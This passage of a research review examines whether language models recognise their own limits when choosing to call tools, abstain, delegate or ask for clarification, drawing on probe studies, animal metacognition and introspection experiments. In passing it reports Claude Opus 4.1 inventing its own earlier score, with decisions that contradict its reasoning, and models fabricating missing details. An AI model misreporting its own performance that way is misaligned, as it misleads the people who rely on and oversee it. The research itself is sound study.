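No single bias explains these results. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but underused the search engine, and Qwen3-4B did the reverse. In seven of the eight cases, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, so its choices had some connection with its competence, but a weak one. Never calling the tool would have produced fewer mismatches than the model's choices in seven of the eight cases.

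The mismatch rate counts needless and missed tool calls equally. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar rates on arithmetic, but Qwen's mismatches were mostly needless uses of a free calculator, while Llama's were mostly problems it attempted without it despite a record of errors on them.

The ten-run rule is also strict. A model that is right nine times in ten has only a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting ten right answers in a row, so the rule will usually label it as needing the tool. Even a model that is right 99 times in 100 gets that label about one time in ten. The two labels are equally likely when unaided competence is about 0.93, so the rule acts as a noisy threshold at that level. Under the threshold rule, that level is appropriate if an error is about fifteen times as bad as a tool call. A free calculator would justify an even higher threshold, but a slow or expensive search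 might justify a lower one.

The average share of TruthfulQA questions counted as needing a tool also depended on the number of runs, falling from 28.2 per cent with ten runs to 22.5 per cent with five and rising to 31.4 per cent with fifteen. Some of the apparent underuse is therefore on questions that the model would probably have answered correctly without a tool.

### Needing help and benefiting from it

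A model may need help that the available tool can't give. For example, a search about a popular misconception may return pages that repeat it. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether their tools improved the answers, but Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did so in *To Call or Not to Call* by comparing answers when the model had no tool, had to use one, or could choose.

In one task, models had to describe people, places and other entities mentioned in real conversations with ChatGPT. Searching improved 44 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions where it had scored poorly or moderately without search, but worsened 32 per cent where it had scored well. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose for itself, so letting it choose brought no gain on average. Taking the better of its answers with and without searching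 for each entity would have given 0.94, though part of that gap is luck, because picking the better of two partly random answers usually raises the score.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on the open models' activations. These networks predicted need better than most of the models' own statements did, but they did not reliably predict whether a search would help. Information about need isn't enough to decide whether to call a tool, so a model that doesn't follow it closely may not be making a mistake.

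### From recognition to action

To find out where the mismatches arise, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on each model's activations, one to predict whether the model needs the tool and the other to predict whether it will call the tool. They trained versions for every layer and each of the last 20 tokens of the question, then tested them on held-out questions. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and remains informative when one outcome is much more common.

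The action probes scored at least 0.4 across most layers and tokens. The need probes reached that score over large regions on arithmetic but much smaller ones on TruthfulQA. The same difference appeared in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, where the need probe reached 0.4 at 86 per cent of positions on arithmetic and 40 per cent on TruthfulQA.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. The weights can be pictured as an arrow, which points from "unnecessary" to "needed" for one probe and from "no call" to "call" for the other. The cosine of the angle between the two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the middle layers the arrows partly aligned, especially for the Qwen models on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last token, where the network determines its next token, they were nearly perpendicular.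 In the 70B model's final layer, the cosines were −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the network represents need and action separately at the point where need should control action. Perpendicular probe directions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If two numbers in the activations almost always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second will make nearly the same predictions, even though their directions are perpendicular. The network might also use the information about need in the middle layers, where the directions partly agree, and no longer require it by the final layers.

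The researchers then traced each question from measured need to the need probe's prediction to the model's action, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on both tasks. In all four combinations of model and task, the largest group of errors consisted of questions on which the probe was right but the model acted otherwise, a mismatch the researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Many of these errors occurred when the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so they did not arise mainly from a weak signal.

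They also made the model follow the need probe on questions held back from training, forcing a tool call when the probe predicted that the model needed one and blocking it otherwise.

| Model and task | Mismatches before | Mismatches after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% |
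| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% |

These figures allow a rough check on the tracing. Once the model always follows the probe, the remaining mismatches are the probe's own errors, so the percentage reduction is the minimum share of the original mismatches in which the probe was right. On arithmetic, at least 61 to 77 per cent of the mismatches fit the knowing-doing gap. On TruthfulQA, the minimum is only 35 to 45 per cent, so the claim that most errors there arise after recognition depends on the tracing alone.

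A deeper problem is that the tracing treats the probe's output as the model's recognition, but the researchers trained the probe to match measured need. The more accurate the probe, the more of the error the method will assign to the step from recognition to action. Suppose a simple rule that flags every sum with more than ten terms replaced the probe. If the rule predicted need better than the model's calls did, the same tracing would find a gap between "knowing" and doing, even though the rule is not part of the model.

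### The effect of asking first

Cheng and colleagues also asked each model whether it needed a tool, and it had to answer "yes" or "no" before answering the original question. Compared with giving the model only the task, this changed whether it called a tool on 18 to 49 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 21 to 35 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions. The largest change, 49.3 per cent, was in Qwen3-8B on arithmetic.

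The models usually acted in line with their stated assessments. Qwen3-8B went against its own on only 2 per cent of the arithmetic problems. But the assessments correlated only weakly with actual need, at 0.23 or less, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question. A written assessment thus strongly affects the tool call even when it is wrong, and any better information in the activations mostly fails to reach the text.

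This result also limits what we can learn from methods like MeCo, in which the model has to assess its need before it acts. Asking for that assessment is an outside prompt, like a therapist asking a patient whether she will need her notebook, and it may lead the model to make choices it would not otherwise make.

### Opening sentences and further training

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion as Cheng and colleagues with a wider range of tasks. Their 18 simulated environments include calculation, factual questions and following the steps of a computer program, each at three levels of difficulty. They count a tool as needed if the model fails one attempt without it. In six models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

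In most cases, the models nonetheless averaged more than one tool call per task, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls as well as needless ones. The researchers therefore used the probe to choose how each response began. If the probe predicted that the model could solve the task without a tool, the software started the response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it started the response with a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38 per cent, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

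If a model has information about its limits and only fails to use it when choosing what to do, training should be able to correct this. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples based on its own successes and failures. Its accuracy rose slightly, but its tool calls did not fall. It made 0.94 per task before training, 0.95 after 900 examples and 1.00 after 6,000. Other training methods might work better, but the model did not easily learn to use a signal that a simple probe could detect after seconds of training.

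### Problems without an answer

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a parallel claim about abstention. They gave five open reasoning models maths problems made unanswerable by changes such as deleting a key fact. In one problem, the models had to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, an operation the problem didn't define. The researchers prompted the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information.

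On a test set of 284 such problems, the weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstained on 16.9 per cent. It invented missing details and gave an answer on 27.8 per cent, and on the other 55.3 per cent it kept reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit. Qwen3-14B did best, abstaining on 54.2 per cent.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning in the failed cases and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could reply "I don't know" when interrupted. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, it often gave the correct reason. But that request reveals that the problem is flawed, so finding the flaw is easier than noticing it unprompted. Repeated interruptions also give the model several chances to say "I don't know".

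Probes provide evidence without such hints. Liu and colleagues trained probes on activations recorded during reasoning about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on. By the end, most classified over 80 per cent of problems correctly, and the probes' AUROC on the test set was between 0.88 and 0.94.

To remedy this, the researchers used the probe to monitor the reasoning. When the probe's score for unanswerability passed a threshold, the software inserted an instruction forbidding further assumptions and ended the reasoning early. This raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate on unanswerable problems from 16.9 to 60.9 per cent, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about one percentage point. Most of the gain came from the instruction, since ending the reasoning early without it raised abstention only to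 26.1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also found that when the models eventually failed to abstain, they had given "I don't know" a lower probability and produced it less often at the interruptions. This suggests that the signal was weaker in those cases and did not reach the threshold, which is a simpler explanation than a broken link between recognition and action. Cheng and colleagues' result supports the broken link instead, since their mismatches persisted when the probe's output was extreme. The two findings come from different tasks and may both be right.

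No model can answer these problems, so even a clear gap between detecting that they are unanswerable and abstaining would not show that a model had ignored self-knowledge.

### What a successful probe leaves open

All these remedies add an outside program that reads the model's activations and then intervenes. Their success confirms that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model uses it when making its own choices.

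The information may also be more about the question than the model. Trillion-scale multiplication is hard for any language model, and the text shows how long the numbers are. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is why their need probes did better on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives few clues to difficulty. It would also help explain why Sun and colleagues' probes did so much better than Kumaran and colleagues' probe for correct answers, which reached an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues used factual questions in a single format, whereas Sun and colleagues mixed trivial tasks with ones designed to be impossible without a tool.

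Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task for both probes, accuracy was 84.8 per cent with the probe trained on the model's own record and 82.2 per cent with the difficulty probe. The advantage is small, and the difficulty probe had fewer training examples. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their main probe may depend on surface signs of difficulty.

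A more direct check is to predict one model's successes from another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that on maths this worked as well as using the model's own activations, as did using the output of a separate program that only converts text into numbers. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its successes slightly better than that program's output, but in two of three models they did only about as well as another model's activations. At least on maths, a probe's success is therefore poor evidence that a model has registered its own limits.

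### An intervention that would decide the matter

Cheng and colleagues altered activations only along the action direction. In mismatched cases, this corrected 94.5 to 100 per cent of the choices on arithmetic and 66 to 99 per cent on TruthfulQA, which indicates that the action direction helps to produce the tool call. They did not steer along the need direction, arguing that no output faithfully reveals what a model internally recognises, and they describe the need probe's evidence as correlational. But the dispute is about whether need affects the tool call, which is itself an output.

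A decisive experiment would compare questions that one model gets wrong and similar models get right with questions for which the reverse is true. The difference in the first model's activations between the two sets would give a pattern for its own failures that depends little on general difficulty. Researchers would record the activations before offering any tool, so that the pattern could not simply reflect preparation for a tool call. They would then add small amounts of the pattern to the model's activations as it processed new questions, and compare the effect with that of a random pattern of the same size.

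If tool calls increased, the model would be using an estimate of its own competence, and its mismatches would come from the estimate's weak influence or a badly placed threshold. If tool calls stayed the same but the model declined more questions or staked fewer points on its answers, there would be a real gap between recognition and action, because the estimate would guide those choices but not tool use. If none of these changed, the probe would have found information that the network does not use for such choices, and there would be no reason to say that the model had registered its limits.

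## Whether the choice tracks the system's own ability or the look of the question

When a model declines, asks for help or calls a tool, it may be responding to its own ability, or only to features that make a question hard for nearly everyone. Both usually lead to the same choices, because questions that look hard tend to be hard. They lead to different choices on questions that look alike but that one system can answer and another can't.

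### Animals that can skip a trial

Psychologists have debated this question about animals for about thirty years. In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a high tone and another for any lower tone. Pressing a third paddle skipped the trial, and the dolphin did this mostly when the tone was only slightly lower than the high one.

Robert Hampton tested memory in rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, recounts that the monkeys' accuracy fell as the delay grew and that they declined tests after long delays.

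Critics replied that reward alone could teach an animal to skip. A dolphin makes many errors and gets little food on tones near the boundary, so it can learn to press the third paddle when it hears one, just as it learned to press the other two. A monkey could learn to decline after a long wait. Another objection is that an animal may skip by default when it has no strong inclination towards any answer.

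*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews the controls researchers devised in reply. Some researchers moved trained animals to new tasks and checked whether they still skipped the hard trials. Others withheld all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, so that an animal could not easily connect a particular skip with its result. In a third control, the animal chooses whether to take the test before it appears, when there are no answers yet to compete with skipping.

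Hampton's monkeys stayed accurate after long delays when they were free to decline the test. If they had declined only because the delay was long, they would have done no better on the long-delay tests they accepted than on those they were forced to take, because the accepted tests would have been an ordinary sample. Something that varied between trials with the same delay must have guided their choices.

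Accuracy on chosen and forced tests should be compared at equal difficulty. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports that monkeys were more accurate overall on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. But they avoided the harder tests, which would raise their accuracy on the tests they chose even if they were following a visible cue rather than judging their own memory.

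*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* describes the usual criterion for self-monitoring, which is that the animal must respond to a private cue, one it generates internally and an observer could not use. Subias and colleagues find a consensus that simple reward learning cannot fully explain the results and that great apes and some macaques monitor some of their own cognitive processes, though the evidence on capuchin monkeys is still unclear. They add that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own memory, so responding to such a cue does not rule out self-monitoring. The same applies to language models. A sensible estimate of success would use both the look of the question and any private signal, so the test is whether the private signal improves the estimate.

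### Answering or passing to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the animal experiments to language models. In its Delegate Game, a model first takes a test alone to record which questions it gets right. It then joins a teammate, and the prompt shows 50 other questions and whether the teammate got each one right. For each new question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

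Ackerman used two collections of questions, 447 on science and 500 on obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. To separate private signals from visible difficulty, he controlled statistically for each question's subject, length, share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where he had access to a model's probabilities, he also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

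Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between a model's success on the first test and its decision to answer was at most 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Success therefore accounts for at most 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in that decision. Few models showed a significant relation on all four sets.

The decisions followed the models' uncertainty more closely than their success. Ackerman measured uncertainty as the entropy of the answer probabilities on the first test, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads the probability evenly. For the best model, the partial correlation between decisions and entropy was nearly 0.5. The probabilities predicted success poorly, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75, so a model that passed when it was uncertain could still pass on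 questions it would have answered correctly. This partly explains why the decisions were less closely related to success.

A model, like an animal, might also delegate simply because no answer has a high probability, which leaves delegation as the most likely option. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first output only its decision to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it had chosen to answer. The relation between entropy and the decision became weaker but generally persisted in the models he selected for this check.

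Newer models did better on three of the four question sets, although all the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and the trend had exceptions. GPT-5, one of the newest, did poorly, possibly because it was so reluctant to delegate. Some models hardly ever passed a question on, even to a teammate who had got every earlier question right, and OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in nearly every test. This reluctance concerns the threshold for delegating, so even a model that estimates its own ability very well could show it. Claude Opus 4.1 had a different problem when the prompt left room for explanations. It sometimes made up its own earlier score, giving 22 per cent once and 64 per cent another time, and its decisions could contradict its reasoning.

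Visible cues often influenced the decisions at least as much as success or entropy did. Nearly 30 per cent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were misleading, because they marked questions on which the models did better than average. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers, though these were among the questions they answered best. A model might do this if it followed a general idea of what people find hard, but not if it tracked its own record.

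Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the option of passing questions to a teammate well enough for the team to beat either one working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. In most cases, the team would have done better if one of them had answered every question.

The controls also cover only the features that Ackerman could list. A fact may be hard for every model because few websites mention it, and the question's topic and length may not reveal that. Ackerman did not control for whether other models got the same question right, so some of the 0.3 may still reflect difficulty that all the models share. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to such a control by using one model's success rate to measure difficulty for the others.

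Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the first test again, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to give a different one without seeing what it said before. It therefore has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that. Many models changed their answers more often than when the prompt merely said that the earlier response had been lost, but at best half as much as they should have. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results on both multiple-choice sets could not be explained by random guessing, picking an implausible option or adding noise. OpenAI's models did best here but delegated too rarely in the other game, so anticipating an answer and judging how likely it is to be right may be separate abilities.

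### One inserted sentence

Ackerman had to infer what signal a model was using, whereas Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) supplied one in *Nudgeability*. They stopped each reasoning model at the end of its chain of thought, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let the model continue. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any difference between the two continuations must come from that sentence.

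The experiment covered nine open models and up to 1,000 questions from each of two collections. MuSiQue questions require the model to combine two facts from passages in the prompt, and the tool finds the most relevant passage. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Gandhi watched a television series first broadcast after his death, and the tool is a web search. Adding a sentence of doubt to the model's reasoning led to more tool calls than adding a sentence of confidence in all 18 combinations of model and collection, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. Stopping the reasoning and restarting it without adding a sentence changed almost nothing.

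The researchers then checked whether the changes suited the model's competence. A change was suitable if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong without it, or switched to answering for itself on a question it had got right. The median share of suitable changes was 42 per cent, only 2 percentage points more than if the same number of changes had been spread randomly across the questions. The random figure is below half because most changes were towards the tool, while the models could answer most of the questions without it.

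The medians hide large differences between models, as these selected results show.

| Model and questions | Extra tool calls after doubt, compared with confidence | Changes that suited competence | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 14.0 points | 58.2% | +18.8 points |
| Gemma4-31B, StrategyQA | 17.3 points | 44.1% | +11.1 points |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 66.5 points | 29.1% | −0.4 points |
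| Gemma4-E2B, MuSiQue | 24.2 points | 36.9% | −7.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, StrategyQA | 70.0 points | 47.7% | −1.1 points |

Qwen3-4B apparently obeyed the sentence mainly where it was appropriate, while Gemma4-E2B did worse than chance. The low scores of the most responsive models are harder to interpret. A model that always obeyed the sentence would change every decision it could, so there would be no selection to measure and its difference from random would be exactly zero, however much information it had about itself. Saxena and Upadhyay also judged competence by a single unaided attempt, so some of their competence labels must be wrong by luck, which makes good selection look worse.

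Inserting the sentence tests how the model responds to a signal of doubt, but not where such a signal would come from. The researchers wrote the sentence and used the same words whether the model was about to be right or wrong, so it contained no information about the question or the model. It is as if the daughter warned her mother before every telephone call that her mother would forget it. If the mother then fetched her notebook, she would be responding to the warning, which is external compensation. She would show some knowledge of her own memory only if she ignored the warning before calls she could remember.

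With no inserted sentence, the models in 17 of the 18 combinations called the tool more often on questions they failed than on those they could answer. The median gap was 5.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the choice tracks the models' own ability, and the gap could also arise if they call the tool on questions that look difficult. The reluctance in Ackerman's game also appeared in a different set-up. When Saxena and Upadhyay replaced the tool with a free expert and told the models that it gave correct answers, the models still answered 64 to 96 per cent of the MuSiQue questions themselves.

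### Predicting oneself better than others can

Researchers can test whether a model uses private information by giving a second model the same question and having both predict the first model's behaviour. If the second model predicts it equally well, the first has shown no advantage from being the model whose behaviour is predicted. Philosophers call such an advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice in themselves without watching what they do.

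Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever isn't introspecting, because anybody else could have read it. The researchers tested whether models could judge their own "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly they pick tokens. Models nearly always judged it to be high after they were asked to write a crazy sentence, and they judged it to be low after a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were.

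Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a different task and found that models predicted their own behaviour better than another model did. They asked models about answers they would give, such as what the second letter of their continuation of a sentence would be. Llama 3.1 70B, after training on examples of its own behaviour, was right 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8 per cent accuracy after training on the same examples. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 per cent. Greater ability can't explain these results, since each model was better than the other at predicting itself.

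They then trained GPT-4o further to change its answers, without training it to predict the new ones. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. This favours the view that the model computes the signal afresh, because a trained habit that stored its past results would have kept predicting the old answers.

The advantage has limits. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. They also could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. When Llama predicted whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer, it was right 74.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, making the same predictions about Llama, was right 76.5 per cent of the time.

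A model could be helped to predict itself simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) accounted for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing 21 open models of varying similarity, including versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English and compared its replies with the probabilities it gave the sentences. Each model's replies agreed with its own probabilities no better than expected from the similarity between models.

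This is a demanding standard. A near twin has learned almost the same things, so it may share most of the first model's strengths and gaps. A model that only matches its near twin is therefore not necessarily relying on the look of the question. A fairer comparison would be with a model of similar ability that knows different facts. But because Binder and colleagues' study involved training, it doesn't show whether ordinary models have the advantage at all. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some reason to think they do, because a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than explanations written by different models, including stronger ones.

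*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels taken from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the initial numerical codes of the input words matched or outperformed the models, so the text was enough to predict the labels. When the researchers derived labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

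They also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. The system would need a second-order representation, a state that represents something about another of its states, such as that an answer was a guess. A rule that prints a warning whenever some internal number is too high could be accurate without such a representation. Other scientists interpreted the animal results in the same way, and Singh and colleagues note that behaviour alone did not settle that debate, which also needed neural evidence.

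A model can use self-knowledge when choosing to decline or ask for help without having a second-order representation. For example, it would be using self-knowledge if it called a search engine whenever a private signal of its chances of success fell below a cut-off.

### Predicting success

Predicting one's answer is also a different task from predicting whether it will be right. Binder and colleagues point out that correctness depends on facts about the world that the model cannot access directly. A model might correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia and have no sign that this answer is wrong.

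In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on this harder task, predicting from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They also trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent. When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen predicted correctness more accurately for both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the right ones. A small model trained on the records of eight models predicted their successes better than separate copies that were each trained on one model's record.

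The tie between Llama and Qwen is less informative than it seems. Llama answers about 78 per cent of these questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have scored about as well as either model. The comparison is therefore unlikely to reveal any private signal Llama has about its own ability.

Such comparisons may also miss private information for a more general reason, which is that similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* reports that pairs of similar models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths questions. On those questions, a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. The researchers therefore tested their probes on the questions where exactly one model was right. For facts, a model's own activations then predicted its success better than the other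 model's did in all nine combinations of models and question sets, by about 5 per cent. The advantage grew in the later layers, as expected if it depended on whether the network had retrieved the fact. For maths there was no advantage at any depth.

Even the 5 per cent gap may overstate how much private information one model has about its own success. On these questions, one model succeeds exactly when the other fails, so any private sign of success in the second model's activations predicts failure for the first. The gap may therefore combine private signals from both models, though it does suggest that at least one model has such a signal. Kadavath and colleagues, using a different method, had also found a small advantage of this kind.

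These results come from probes, and none of the models was choosing whether to answer. The probes found a real but small private signal about facts, which gives the internal-estimate view some support, but no evidence of one about maths. A model may not need such a signal in maths, though, since the length of the numbers usually shows when to call the calculator.

The trained-habit view explains why visible cues, including misleading ones, have so much influence in Ackerman's game. It does less to explain why decisions still partly followed entropy after the controls, unless training stored something about each model's own record. *Nudgeability* bears on the view that systems register their limits but fail to act on them, because it narrows down where the failure could be. An expression of doubt strongly affects tool calls once it is in the text. If a network does contain good information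 about its chances, the more likely problem is that this information seldom produces or corrects the expression of doubt.

### Two models and the questions that divide them

An experiment could decide between these readings by giving two models of about the same overall ability the option to decline questions on which they differ. To find those questions, researchers could ask each model thousands of factual questions without tools, repeating each question 20 times, and keep the ones that one model nearly always gets right and the other nearly always gets wrong. With a single attempt per question, many of the apparent differences would be luck. The researchers would then give both models the selected questions in the same words, with the option to decline, and count how often each model uses it.

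Both models are necessary, as the following invented results show.

| Questions | A declines, if it follows looks | B declines, if it follows looks | A declines, if it uses private information | B declines, if it uses private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A can answer | 30% | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Only B can answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Model A behaves identically in both cases. It declines 20 points more often on the questions it can't answer, and anyone who tested it alone might credit it with self-knowledge. In the first case, however, B also declines 50 per cent of the questions that only B can answer, so those questions simply look harder. Write *d* for the rate at which a model declines a set of questions. The quantity to measure is

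½ [*d*(A, only B can answer) − *d*(A, only A can answer) + *d*(B, only A can answer) − *d*(B, only B can answer)].

Apparent difficulty that is the same for both models cancels out, leaving (20 − 20)/2 = 0 points in the first case and (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5 points in the second.

A positive result could still come from a rule about topics. For example, A might be weak on villages and have learned to decline questions about them. To rule this out, the experimenter should choose equal numbers of questions of each kind within every topic. If the difference remains, the models have information about particular questions. Teaching A some of the missing answers would then show whether that information is a stored record or a fresh estimate.

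If the difference were zero and probes could still separate each model's own successes from its failures on these questions, that would mean the networks contain the information but don't use it, as the third view holds. If the probes failed too, habits based on the look of the question would be the better explanation. A rougher first version of the comparison needs no new experiment, because Ackerman's models all took the same tests. For each pair of models, one could keep the questions that only one of them got right and compare which ones each passed to its teammate.

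## Whether requests for help follow what help is worth

A model that knew its chance of success on every question could still ask for help at the wrong times, because the consultation rule also depends on the expert's accuracy and fee. Some requests, though, are unrelated to the system's ability and have to be set aside first.

### Unclear requests and missing ability

*What Is a Clarification?* by Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The user may mean the 1967 film, where the answer is Sterling Holloway, or the 2016 film, where it is Scarlett Johansson. A model that knows both casts still can't tell which film the user means, so it has to ask. If the model knows neither cast, learning which film the user means won't help, and it needs a search engine or a better-informed person. The need for help comes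 from the model's own limits only in this second case.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, measured how much clarification alone can improve accuracy. They used AmbigQA, a collection of real Google questions for which annotators wrote out the possible meanings. Six models answered either the original question or a version that spelled out the intended meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1 to 68.7 per cent, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1 to 33.7. Even perfect clarifying questions would barely have raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy, because it mostly lacked the facts.

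Baan and colleagues then showed each model ten of its own answers to a question. They told the model to ask for clarification if the answers reflected different readings of the question, abstain if they contradicted one another on the facts, and answer if they agreed. All six models became more accurate on the questions they still answered, but they had trouble telling when to clarify from when to abstain. That is understandable, since answers that name two different actors could refer to two films or be different guesses about one film.

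The two reasons for asking also interact. Tang and colleagues propose that a model should abstain if it can give none of the valid answers, answer if it can give exactly one, and ask for clarification if it can give several. The same question therefore calls for different responses from different models, and a model needs some self-knowledge to choose the right one. To find out which answers a model can give, they have it list candidates, write a precise question for each, and answer that question several times. A candidate counts if the model reliably gives it again. In most settings, choosing the response by the number of candidates that passed this test worked better than explaining the rule in the prompt.

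The rule is debatable when only one answer remains. A model may know that an earlier *Jungle Book* film exists without knowing its cast. If it just replies "Scarlett Johansson", a user who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out meanings a model can recognise but can't answer. The model could handle most such cases by naming the film in its reply.

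### How models learn to ask for clarification

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5 per cent of them. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask for clarification even less often.

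This looks like the gap between recognition and action described by the third view, but it is probably smaller than the two figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from overusing that label. Coding agents also tend to proceed without asking. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test that gives them vague instructions, the most common failure in a single exchange is to silently assume a meaning, for example that "clean up" the data always means deleting missing values.

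Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to ask clarifying questions. In one of their test questions, the user wants a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. During training, another model plays the user and has access to the intended year. The model being trained gets a bonus of 0.3 for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous. It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous question without asking, or asks for clarification of a clear one. It also gets a larger reward if the simulated user's reply makes the correct answer more probable according to a fixed copy of the model, which discourages vague questions such as "Can you tell me more?". The accompanying table shows how often three versions of Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on questions about financial tables.

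| Version | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0% | 0% |
| Then trained with these rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The model clearly learned something from the rewards that it had not learned from prompting or examples, but it still asks for clarification too often. Only 16 per cent of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so if the test had the same mix, about three in five of the model's requests for clarification were about questions that were already clear.

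The bonus depends on how annotators labeled the question, not on whether the model could answer it. As with the question about the dog's weight, this trains the model by category and doesn't necessarily teach it anything about its own weaknesses.

### Robots that ask when several actions remain plausible

An earlier method, KnowNo, handles both reasons for asking with one rule. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option *y* a probability *f*(*y*).

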